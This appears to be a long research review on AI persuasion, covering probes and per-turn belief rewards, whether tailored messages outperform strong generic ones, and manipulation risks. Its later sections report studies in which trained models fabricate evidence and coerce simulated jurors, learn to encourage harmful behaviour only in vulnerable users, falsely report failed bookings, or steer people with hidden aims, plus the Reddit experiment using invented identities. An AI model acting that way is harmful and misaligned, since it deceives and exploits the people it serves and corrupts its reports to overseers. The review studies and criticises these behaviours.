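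In the human conversations, the success probe was most accurate around turns 8 to 12 of about 20, when people typically said whether they would donate. Small talk and goodbyes then made it less accurate. After one persuadee had clearly refused, the probe's estimate of success rose again when the conversation ended with "Have a nice day!" In the conversations between language models, the probe was of little use until the last turn or two, because the simulated persuadees stayed sceptical until then. A policy trained only on these simulated conversations might learn to keep arguing with a real person who had already decided.

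No method consistently gave the best personality results. One persuadee's agreeableness score fell sharply when they asked a clarifying question, so the probe may have partly measured how well the conversation was going. This is another reason to doubt the near-perfect personality estimates that Zeng and colleagues got from the same conversations.

Tactics were also hard to label. When GPT-4 and a human labelled them in the Save the Children conversations, their agreement was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore judged the tactic probe by how closely its overall mix of labels matched that of another model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The probe came closer than asking Llama directly did, but this doesn't show that its labels were correct.

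The probes also detected more emotional appeals in conversations with extroverts, which Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest may mean that extroverts are more susceptible to them. But the correlation is between extroversion and the use of emotional appeals, not their success. Persuaders may have been more emotional with talkative people. Jaipersaud and colleagues ran the probes only on finished conversations, and did not show that a system using them to choose its next tactic would persuade more people.

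### Rewarding each turn

If someone agrees after seven turns, it's hard to know which turn persuaded them. A reinforcement learning system rewarded only at the end has to work this out from many conversations. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) address this in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* by training a system against a simulated persuadee and checking the persuadee's beliefs after every turn.

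The simulated persuadee is a language model, Qwen3-14B, with a hidden profile that includes its reasons for resisting. In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to convince the head of critical care to give up a sepsis protocol that he helped develop. Her strongest argument is that the hospital's accreditation is at risk, but his profile makes him resist more firmly at any hint of an administrative motive. The persuader has to find this out by talking to him.

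After each reply, the system makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the simulated persuadee three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it is more open to the proposal than before. The persuader never sees these questions, and they don't become part of the conversation. For each question, the system reads the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" and subtracts the second from the first. The average over the three questions is the belief score B, which runs from −1 to 1. The reward for turn t is

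(Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2.

If one answer goes from 20% yes and 80% no to 70% yes and 30% no, its score rises from −0.6 to 0.4. If the other two answers stay the same, B rises by a third of a point and the turn earns about 0.17. Because this credit depends on the change in B, the persuader gets none for a persuadee who was receptive from the start.

At the end of the conversation, the persuader also receives 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. Another language model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for strategy. The turn rewards are meant to show which turns helped. They count for half their value, so they add up to much less than the final points. Raising B from −1 to 0.7, roughly what the trained persuader achieved, earns about 0.4 points over the whole conversation.

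Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in this way and tested it on 120 new scenarios:

| Persuader | Full acceptance |
|---|---|
| Best of five models given only a prompt | 25.8% |
| Trained on turn rewards only | 19.2% |
| Trained on the final decision only | 24.2% |
| Trained on the final decision and strategy score | 35.8% |
| Trained on all three | 52.5% |

Turn rewards helped only when weighted correctly. At full weight instead of half, the best result was 30.0%. The simulated persuadees reached about the same belief score as before but agreed less often, apparently because the persuader had learned to make them more receptive without getting them to commit. A system that chose tactics by predicted belief change could have the same problem with real people. In the petition study, effects on attitudes and signatures were almost unrelated.

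The trained persuader asked about the other party's concerns in about 80% of its opening messages, then moved on to concrete plans and requests for a decision. The charity chatbot similarly asks what is holding someone back. The prompt for every persuader included the advice "Diagnose first", and the strategy score rewarded the same behaviour, although Liu and colleagues write that the model learned this pattern without explicit instructions about the order of a conversation. They acknowledge that success partly measures how well a system follows the advice. The simulated persuadees also had rules that the persuader could learn to satisfy, such as ending a conversation when two turns in a row added nothing new.

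The policy worked on simulated persuadees it hadn't trained with. In a subset of 60 scenarios, it won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna 75% of the time and from Claude Haiku 4.5 45% of the time, more than any of the prompted persuaders in that comparison. All of these persuadees were language models, so the results don't establish how well the policy would persuade people. The training method also can't be applied directly to people, because nobody can read the probabilities behind a person's answers. Asking people after every message whether they feel more open to a proposal could affect how they respond to the next message, because they would remember the question.

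## Does tailoring by AI persuade better than one good approach for everyone?

Researchers disagree about how well tailoring works. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) describes its benefits in politics as "well-established", while *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues) describes the results as mixed. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what experiments compared tailored messages with. A message tailored to one person can be more persuasive than a message tailored to somebody else, a human opponent or a hastily written generic advertisement, but no more persuasive than the best single message for everyone.

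### Giving the persuader a file on the person

The largest test is part of the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who gave some of their AI persuaders information about the person and withheld it from others at random. They tried three methods:

- Prompting: the model's instructions included the person's starting agreement score and their written explanation of it.
- Training: the researchers trained models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with the score, the explanation and nine further facts. These were age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and the importance of the issue to the person.
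- Scoring: the reward model that picked the best draft of each reply received the same information.

Across all three methods, having information about the person made the persuaders 0.43 percentage points (pp) more persuasive (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method gained more than 1 pp in any of the studies. The effect is probably real, but it is only about a twentieth of the 9.4 pp by which an average conversation moved people. Telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to persuade, added 2.29 pp (1.84 to 2.75), about five times as much, and required no information about anyone.

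Two of the other tactics in the experiments, moral reframing and deep canvassing (drawing out the person's views before offering arguments), depend on adapting to the person, and both did significantly worse than the bare instruction. They may have left fewer turns for presenting facts in a conversation of at most ten. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of factual claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions.

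The persuaders without a file still learned about the person during the conversation. If someone tells a chatbot that a policy costs too much, any competent model will respond about the cost. Over an average of seven turns, it will probably hear many of the reasons the person wrote down beforehand. The 0.43 pp therefore measures the value of having that information before the conversation starts, beyond what the model gains by adapting during it. Measuring the full value of adaptation would require a comparison with a chatbot that ignored what people said, and those exchanges would barely resemble conversations.

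### Matched and mismatched messages

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports much more favourable results from four studies with 1,788 people. In the first, GPT-3 wrote one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants marked their preference on a scale with one ad at each end. Extraverts leaned towards the ad written for extraverts, and people high in openness or conscientiousness also preferred the ads written for them. Agreeableness made no clear difference.

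This shows that people with different personalities prefer different ads, but not that either ad is better than one written for everybody. Suppose extraverts give the ad written for extraverts 5 out of 7 and the ad written for introverts 4, while introverts do the reverse. A matched ad then beats a mismatched one by a point. But if both groups would give a good generic ad 5.5, the company should send everyone the generic ad.

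Matz and colleagues found significant effects in 20 of 33 tests, but most of those tests had no generic message. They acknowledge that they can't say how much of the effect comes from matched messages doing better and how much from mismatched messages doing worse. The first study in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* has the same limitation because it compares better matches with worse ones. In two samples with a total of 1,244 people, participants rated ten real political ads as more persuasive the closer the ad's "openness" score was to their own.

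Only the last study by Matz and colleagues compared tailored ads with generic ones. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured, and used ChatGPT to write ads for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers that matched each person's most distinctive trait. On the first Rome ad they saw, people who got a tailored version rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw a generic one, and were willing to pay $117 more for the trip. When the researchers compared each person's responses to both versions, the differences shrank to 0.24 points and $58 but were still significant. The gains for the sneaker ads were smaller and could have been due to chance.

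The generic ads were a weak baseline. ChatGPT wrote five from the prompt "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome", and each participant saw one at random. Nobody tried to find the best of the five or improve them. The tailored ads may also have been longer. In the examples Matz and colleagues print, the generic Rome ad has about 70 words, while the three tailored ones have roughly 90, 110 and 120. If most of the ads differed like this, people may have preferred the tailored ones for their extra detail. Showing the same tailored ads to people with other personalities would test this. If those people liked the ads just as much, the match to personality would not explain the ads' success.

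### What the 81.2% figure compares

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate a topic for ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another participant, each arguing for a randomly assigned side. Some opponents received information on the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

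The table shows the change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent, compared with a debate between two people who had no such information.

| Opponent | Without personal data | With personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Human | (baseline) | −15.7% |
| GPT-4 | +21.9% | +81.2% |

Only the 81.2% increase is statistically significant. It compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Isolating tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The odds are about 49% higher with the data (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49).

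The original article described this difference as significant (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) attributes that result to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). The correction states that this comparison alone can't establish that tailoring helped.

The GPT-4 debate experiment also doesn't establish that tailoring failed, because each GPT-4 condition had only 150 debates, too few to measure the difference precisely. A common conversion turns a 48.7% rise in odds into about 0.22 standard deviations. If people's answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about 5.5 pp, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 11. The 0.43 pp that Hackenburg and colleagues found lies inside this interval, so the two experiments don't contradict each other.

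Two features of the debates may also have made tailoring look more effective than it would be elsewhere. GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so the version without personal data couldn't present many facts. And people tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend, except when they debated the version of GPT-4 that had their personal data. Its advantage may partly be that it kept people from persuading themselves of the side they were defending, which is less of an issue when nobody has asked them to defend one.

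Later researchers have nonetheless treated the 81.2% as the effect of personalisation. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used it to decide how many participants they needed. Among their 835 participants, those who read GPT-4 texts tailored to their profiles changed their attitudes no more than those who read neutral texts. The study included no untailored GPT-4 texts, so it can't show whether tailoring made the texts more persuasive or less.

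Combining published studies doesn't yet help much. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons of AI with human persuaders, but only one involved personalisation, and it came from the same debate experiment.

### Tests against a strong generic message

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) is a demanding test of tailored messages. GPT-4 wrote short messages on four political issues. Some participants read a message tailored to their own demographic and political attributes, some read one tailored to incorrect attributes, and some read a generic message that the researchers call the "best message". The table shows how many percentage points each type of message moved people's opinions compared with a control group.

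| Issue | Tailored correctly | Generic | Tailored incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On NATO, the generic messages were significantly more persuasive than both the correctly and the incorrectly tailored ones. Correctly tailored messages were almost six times as persuasive as incorrectly tailored ones, so an experiment that left out the generic messages would have made tailoring look very effective. On digital privacy, the tailored messages averaged higher than the generic ones, but it made no difference whether they were tailored to the right person, so any advantage probably didn't come from a good fit.

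Averaged over the issues, the generic messages outperformed the tailored ones by 1.37 percentage points, but this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.226). The 95% interval for the effect of tailoring, calculated from that P-value, is about −3.6 to +0.9 points. A large benefit from tailoring is therefore unlikely in this setting, but a small one, such as 0.43 points, is still possible.

More information about people didn't clearly help. Each additional attribute in the prompt was associated with a non-significant gain of 0.13 percentage points, and messages based on nine attributes were no more persuasive than messages based on one. Hackenburg and Margetts offer three possible explanations for the lack of a benefit. The strongest case for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may be wrong about what people in a given group believe. Or it may get the group's most common view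 right but write as though every member held it, which could come across as a stereotype.

A better model could overcome the second and third problems but not the first. The experiment can't distinguish between these problems, and it tested only one model and one way of prompting it. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree with critics that the experiment doesn't rule out AI improving personalised persuasion.

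Two other studies of political messages reached similar conclusions. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored messages nor interactive conversations were clearly more persuasive than one generic AI message. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) found that choosing which campaign ads to show people based on a single attribute worked as well as using several, such as ideology, age and moral values.

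People have described that last result in very different ways. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." Hackenburg and Margetts cite the same study as evidence that microtargeting has a significant advantage on some issues. Both can be right if Rand meant targeting by many attributes at once. In that case, a campaign could benefit from showing different ads to Democrats and Republicans but gain nothing by dividing each party further by age and values.

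### Donations and tailoring to the wrong person

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations instead of opinions. In two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant saw six short social media posts, each for a different cancer charity, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Two posts matched the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, two were generic, and two targeted the opposite kind of person. For example, an older, right-leaning, religious man might see a post meant for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion. GPT-4.5 wrote one post of each kind and a human wrote the other.

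In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and posts tailored to the wrong person raised less. In the second, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, significantly more than the 11.1% for generic posts. Posts tailored to the wrong person received 11.0%, about the same as generic ones, but people rated the AI's mismatched posts as less persuasive than its generic ones (4.55 versus 4.94 out of 7).

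It isn't clear that the AI's tailoring produced the gain in the second experiment. Caffier and colleagues used the same AI posts in both experiments but changed the human writers. In the first, students and graduates with training in behavioural science wrote for all 24 demographic groups. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and could win a bonus for the most successful posts. Caffier and colleagues think this closer fit explains the better result. In the second experiment, people also found the AI's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic ones (4.93 against 4.94). But the effect of tailoring on donations did not differ significantly between AI and human posts, so the AI's tailoring may have contributed.

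The gain is also tiny, about a quarter of a cent per post. All six charities were competing for the same ten cents on the same page, so a tailored post could do well by taking money from the others. This design can't show whether tailoring increases the total people give, which is what a charity would want to know.

Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers to use generic appeals when they aren't sure their data are accurate. The harm from mistakes would depend on how wrong the data are. Nearly everything was wrong in their mismatched posts, while a real system might get someone's age right and their politics wrong. But such systems also make systematic mistakes. For example, one model classified half the women in a set of ChatGPT histories as men.

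### Advertisements matched to personality

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compares ads by AI with ads by humans, so it isn't evidence for or against tailoring. In the first study, 400 people chose between ads by AI and by human experts, both written for the same personality trait. They preferred the AI's ads 51.1% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. In the second study, 800 people chose between AI and human ads based on general principles of persuasion, and preferred the AI's 59.1% of the time. The AI did best with appeals to authority (63.0%) and consensus (62.5%).

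The second study also used ads with images and a different baseline of human-made ads, so comparing the two studies can't show whether AI is better at general persuasion than at tailoring. Neither study compared a tailored ad with a generic one, so a company could learn from them that AI can replace its copywriters, but not whether it should pay for data on its customers' personalities.

### Why the results disagree

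A weak baseline can make almost any tailored message look good. An extreme case is a preprint that Caffier and colleagues cite, in which people donated more after a personalised conversation with a chatbot than after a non-personalised one about an unrelated topic. Only the first group had heard a case for donating, so the result is little evidence that personalisation helped. Matz and colleagues' one-line prompt for a Rome ad is a fairer baseline, but it is still easier to beat than a chatbot told to present as many facts as it can.

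Chance explains some of the disagreement too. With 76,977 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues could estimate the effect of personalisation to within about 0.2 pp. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so a similar experiment with about 770 people would have a margin of about 2 pp. It could easily show a gain of 2 pp or a loss of 1 pp when the true effect was 0.43 pp. If researchers and journals favour significant results, the small studies people hear about will tend to be those that overestimated the benefit.

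The experiments also differed in what information they gave the AI. It can only guess what people care about from their age and party, but it can respond directly to reasons they have stated. If Carla writes that she doesn't trust charities to spend money well, a chatbot can tell her how the charity spends it, which it would be much less able to work out from knowing that she is a 34-year-old extravert. Stated reasons should be most valuable in a letter or advertisement, where the persuader gets only one attempt and can't ask questions. Yet Hackenburg and Margetts, Matz and colleagues, and Caffier and colleagues all tailored their single messages to demographics, political attributes or personality. Hackenburg and colleagues did use stated reasons in 2025, but in conversations, where the chatbot given no information about the person could still find out their reasons.

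Tailoring may improve people's opinion of a message more than it changes what they do afterwards. In one preregistered study, Matz and colleagues showed each participant one of two iPhone ads and one of two political speeches. People rated messages that matched their personality or politics as more effective. But matching had no significant effect on how much they would hypothetically pay for the phone or donate to the politician. Extraverts were willing to pay more for the phone whichever ad they saw.

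The 0.43 percentage point gain in agreement could come with a larger gain in action, a smaller one or none, because effects on attitudes were almost unrelated to effects on signatures in the petition experiments.

### Choosing a tactic for each person

Most of these experiments tested whether an AI can rewrite a message to suit someone. A persuasion profile instead predicts which tactics will work on someone, such as that a story will persuade Ben but an expert's endorsement won't. An AI could be bad at writing for extraverts and still be good at predicting who responds to stories, or the reverse, so these experiments don't settle whether predicting tactics makes persuasion more effective.

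Few studies compare using AI to predict which message will persuade each person with giving everyone the best single message. The reanalysis of the flu-vaccination trials made this comparison and estimated gains from tailoring, while the trial of the smoking chatbot found no clear benefit.

*Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* makes the same comparison for messages about energy-efficient light bulbs. The best single message, about energy independence, led people to choose bulbs with an average energy intensity of 1.88, where lower is better. Choosing each person's message from the twenty most informative characteristics reduced this to 1.84. With only ten characteristics, the reduction was 0.01, which can still mean more than half a percent less energy. The extra characteristics helped here, unlike in the political experiments, perhaps because the method learned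 from people's responses which ones mattered, whereas GPT-4 had to infer how to use the attributes it received.

No published experiment on AI conversations appears to have directly compared tailoring with using one good approach for everyone. In the closest test, a model prompted to choose among all the tactics changed attitudes less than one that used facts with everyone. But the model had to choose by its own judgment, without any record of which tactics had worked on similar people.

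The 2025 experiments may already contain the data for a better test. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the eight prompts at random and recorded participants' characteristics, so researchers could estimate which prompt suits whom, as Shchetkina and Berman did for the flu messages. The article instead reports each prompt's average effect. On average, the prompt to use facts beat the next-best prompt by 0.92 pp. If the predictable difference between a person's responses to these two prompts had a standard deviation of 2 pp across people, choosing a prompt for each person would gain about 0.4 pp over using the facts prompt for everyone, according to Shchetkina and Berman's formula. If the standard deviation were 1 pp, the gain would be about 0.1 pp.

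## How does this ability change the risk of manipulation when the stakes are high?

In the largest test, tailoring made AI persuaders only 0.43 percentage points more persuasive on average. An effect that small would hardly matter if the worst outcome were a small unwanted purchase, but it could matter a great deal if it led even a few people to lose their savings or stop taking their medicine. The risk also depends on what a system is allowed to do with its predictions, and most of the systems described so far learn only from whether the attempt to persuade succeeded.

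### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation skips that process by deceiving them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that manipulators pursue hidden aims, often by exploiting people's biases and emotional weaknesses. A message can therefore be manipulative even if it is entirely true. For example, a lender whose records show that grieving people agree to more could offer a man a loan in the week after his wife's funeral without telling him anything false.

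The name of a tactic doesn't determine whether a message is manipulative. If Carla doubts that a charity spends its money well, the charity's chatbot can cite the accountant who audits it or invent one. Both messages appeal to authority, so a persuasion profile would record them under the same heading.

Suppose the real accountant persuades 20% of people like Carla, and an invented one with a more impressive career persuades 30%. A system that earns one point per donation will learn to invent accountants, because its reward doesn't depend on whether the accountant exists. It would tell the truth only if it lost more than 0.1 points for each lie, and someone would have to set that penalty and catch the lies.

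### What a reward for changing beliefs favours

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a reward of this kind, using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade another model, playing a juror, to convict. The prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when it made something up. Its reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

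A language model then checked each game for 42 tactics. The researchers class 31 as aligned, such as logical appeals, and 11 as misaligned, such as threats, false information and pressing the juror to change its belief. Against a stubborn juror, who started at a probability of 0.1, the smaller of two untrained prosecutor models raised the probability by 0.49 and the larger by 0.37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.9. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, although nobody had told the models to lie.

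The researchers compared 8,800 games to see which tactics the reward favours, adjusting for the case, the prosecutor model and its prompt. Misrepresenting the evidence, coercing the juror and giving false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with a large change in belief. Several honest tactics, including logical appeals, were also associated with larger changes. The reward gave the prosecutor no reason to avoid dishonesty, though it didn't favour dishonesty for its own sake.

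These are correlations from a simulated juror. One of the coercive lines was "I urge you to update your belief", which may work much better on a language model that has to report a probability than on a person. The same model played the juror and identified the tactics, so its blind spots could affect both. The closest evidence from real people is milder. In 2025, when Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to pick the most persuasive replies, the share of accurate claims fell by about 2 percentage points.

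When the researchers deducted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned tactic in the simulated trials, the prosecutors used fewer than half as many, but training then improved their persuasiveness by only about a quarter. Describing the forbidden tactics in the prompt also helped at first, but the benefit faded as training went on. Some of the fabrications may not have been deliberate, because training also made the models worse at recognising claims they had made up.

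### One profile, many purposes

Another concern, which Kaptein and Eckles raised in 2010, is that a profile of what persuades someone can serve any end. A music service's record of what she likes to hear is of little use for selling her insurance, but a persuasion profile kept by her exercise coach could also help a lender or a political campaign. She may have agreed to the coaching without imagining either use.

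She may also never notice that the system is adapting to her. Kaptein and Eckles point out that these systems can work without disclosing that they adapt, and generally work less well when they disclose it. A music service loses nothing by explaining that it chose a song because she liked a similar one, but telling her that a doctor is being quoted because doctors tend to persuade her would probably make the doctor less convincing.

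The evidence is mixed on whether disclosure reduces a persuader's advantage. In the experiment with heart rate and pupil sensors, the chatbot's advantage shrank once people knew about the sensing, but Carrella and colleagues found that warning people about microtargeting did not eliminate its advantage. It is also uncertain how well a profile built for one purpose works for another. The students in Kaptein and Eckles's later experiments responded consistently from week to week, but the messages were all about books. Someone who follows a coach's advice about taking the stairs may still distrust every expert a lender quotes.

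### Advice with a hidden aim

Sabour and colleagues tested how easily an AI assistant with a hidden aim can steer people. They gave 233 people three hypothetical decisions each, either about money or about an emotional problem such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had four options, one good for the participant and three harmful. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant and rated them again. The harmful financial options included a product that did not exist.

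One assistant tried to help. A second secretly aimed to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

| Assistant | Financial decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Emotional decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Found it helpful (financial) | Found it helpful (emotional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 97.5% | 87.1% |
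| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% |

(The article's abstract gives the first two financial figures as 35.8% and 62.3%, which still leaves a gap of more than 26 points.)

Giving the assistant a list of tactics led to no more harmful choices than giving it only a hidden aim, and may have made its ulterior motive easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people who talked to the assistant with tactics mentioned signs of such a motive, compared with 13.2% for the assistant with only a hidden aim. A modern language model apparently needs no instruction in psychology to mislead people, so restricting access to lists of tactics would do little to prevent it.

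Participants had nothing to lose from their decisions, and each of the six groups had only about 39 people. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. This was responsible, but it left out many of the people for whom manipulation would be most dangerous. Participants with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices (p = 0.03), but the researchers examined many characteristics, so this is weak evidence about whom an assistant could most easily exploit.

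Knowing that an adviser is a machine may not put people on their guard. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against people's opinions on matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. But people may argue harder when their savings are at stake.

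### Learning whom to manipulate

A system can also learn to pick out vulnerable people without anyone asking it to build a profile. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with Llama 3 8B, a small open model trained on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people who wanted to do something harmful, such as go back to using drugs. Another language model played the users and rated each reply. Over several rounds, the researchers trained the therapist towards replies with good ratings and away from those with bad ones.

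Most of the simulated users gave good ratings to sound advice. The rest, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, gave good ratings when the therapist encouraged their harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were in this second group, the model, acting as the therapist, learned to encourage the harmful behaviour with them and give everyone else appropriate advice. Telling the two groups apart earned the highest score, because always giving sound advice would lose the approval of the 2%, and encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%.

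Williams and colleagues found the same result when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

The model's scores on standard tests for toxicity and for flattering users did not change, presumably because those tests contained few prompts resembling those of the vulnerable users. Removing harmful conversations from the training data had mixed results. In another setting, a booking assistant had learned to falsely tell users that failed bookings had gone through. Filtering stopped the lying, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead.

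The researchers simulated all the users and decided in advance that some would reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. It does show that a rare group can be enough, which matters because companies have an obvious interest in training on free ratings from their customers.

### What a small average can hide

Suppose 2,000 people in a population of 100,000 are vulnerable to some form of manipulation, and a system screens everyone for this vulnerability. It correctly flags 80% of the vulnerable people and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

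| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 25% of the flagged people are vulnerable, so the screen is a poor way to judge any individual, but that share is still much higher than the 2% in the whole population. If a fraudulent message succeeds with one in five vulnerable people and nobody else, sending it to all 100,000 people produces 400 victims. Sending it only to the flagged people produces 320 victims with 6.5% of the messages, and reaches far fewer people who might recognise the fraud and report it.

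A real screen would probably be less accurate, since guesses about personality from text are much weaker than this. Even if it caught only 30% of the vulnerable people, with the same false alarm rate, about 11% of those flagged would be vulnerable, more than five times the share in the population.

In the earlier charity example, weak predictions removed most of the gain because sending everyone the endorsement already worked nearly as well, and each mistake lost a donation. A fraudster who contacts the wrong person usually wastes only a message. Predictions too poor to improve a fundraising campaign could therefore still be useful for fraud.

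The average effect would reveal very little of this harm. With 320 victims in 100,000 people, a random sample of 1,000 would include about three. Averages on an opinion scale have the same problem. The average shift is 0.4 points if everyone moves by 0.4, but also if 2% of people move by 20 points and the rest don't move at all. Nothing suggests that the 0.43-point gain from tailoring was concentrated in this way, but the average alone can't rule it out.

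In an election, the average effect of persuasion is close to what matters, because a hundred changed votes have the same effect on the result whoever casts them. In decisions about health and money, small benefits to many people don't make up for harm to a few. For example, persuading a thousand people to walk a little further doesn't offset the harm of persuading one patient to stop taking insulin.

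### The Reddit experiment

In 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView revealed that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had been using AI to persuade people there without their knowledge. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their view, they award it a "delta". According to The Decoder, the researchers posted 1,783 AI-written comments over about four months and received 137 deltas.

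For some comments, a separate model read the person's posting history and inferred their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that this model's instructions included the false statement that users had given informed consent. The AI accounts also posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

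The Decoder gives success rates of 18% for personalised comments and 17% for generic ones, compared with about 3% for ordinary users. These percentages can't be shares of all comments, since 137 deltas from 1,783 comments is less than 8%. They also come from an unpublished draft. If they are roughly right, inferring people's traits added about one percentage point, and generic comments would have been almost as effective while intruding far less on anyone's privacy. The invented identities are a more obvious form of manipulation than the tailoring, because readers had no way to check them.

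The researchers argued that the importance of the topic justified breaking the forum's rules. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the moderators complained to the university, whose ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university called the risks minimal and declined to block publication. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and they apologised.

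Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* adds that the university later disclaimed responsibility, saying the lead researcher had left before the experiment began. Its ethics committee had warned that the project was "exceptionally challenging" and advised following Reddit's rules. The committee now plans to review such studies more strictly and to consult online communities first.

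### Is it happening outside experiments?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for evidence of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found very little, despite experiments suggesting that AI is persuasive. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is between 170 and 340 long conversations for every 100,000 voters targeted.

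Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because advertisements aren't conversations and many other things affect an election. Foreign influence campaigns seem to have struggled too. None of the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report on them, from 2024, had gained a real audience.

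Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would not transform what campaigns can afford.

An assistant that people already use has their attention, so it offers a better test. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

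Basic income seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the platform, 40% of the first group never saw it mentioned. Among those who did, views shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because the chatbot's remarks were brief. The first group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

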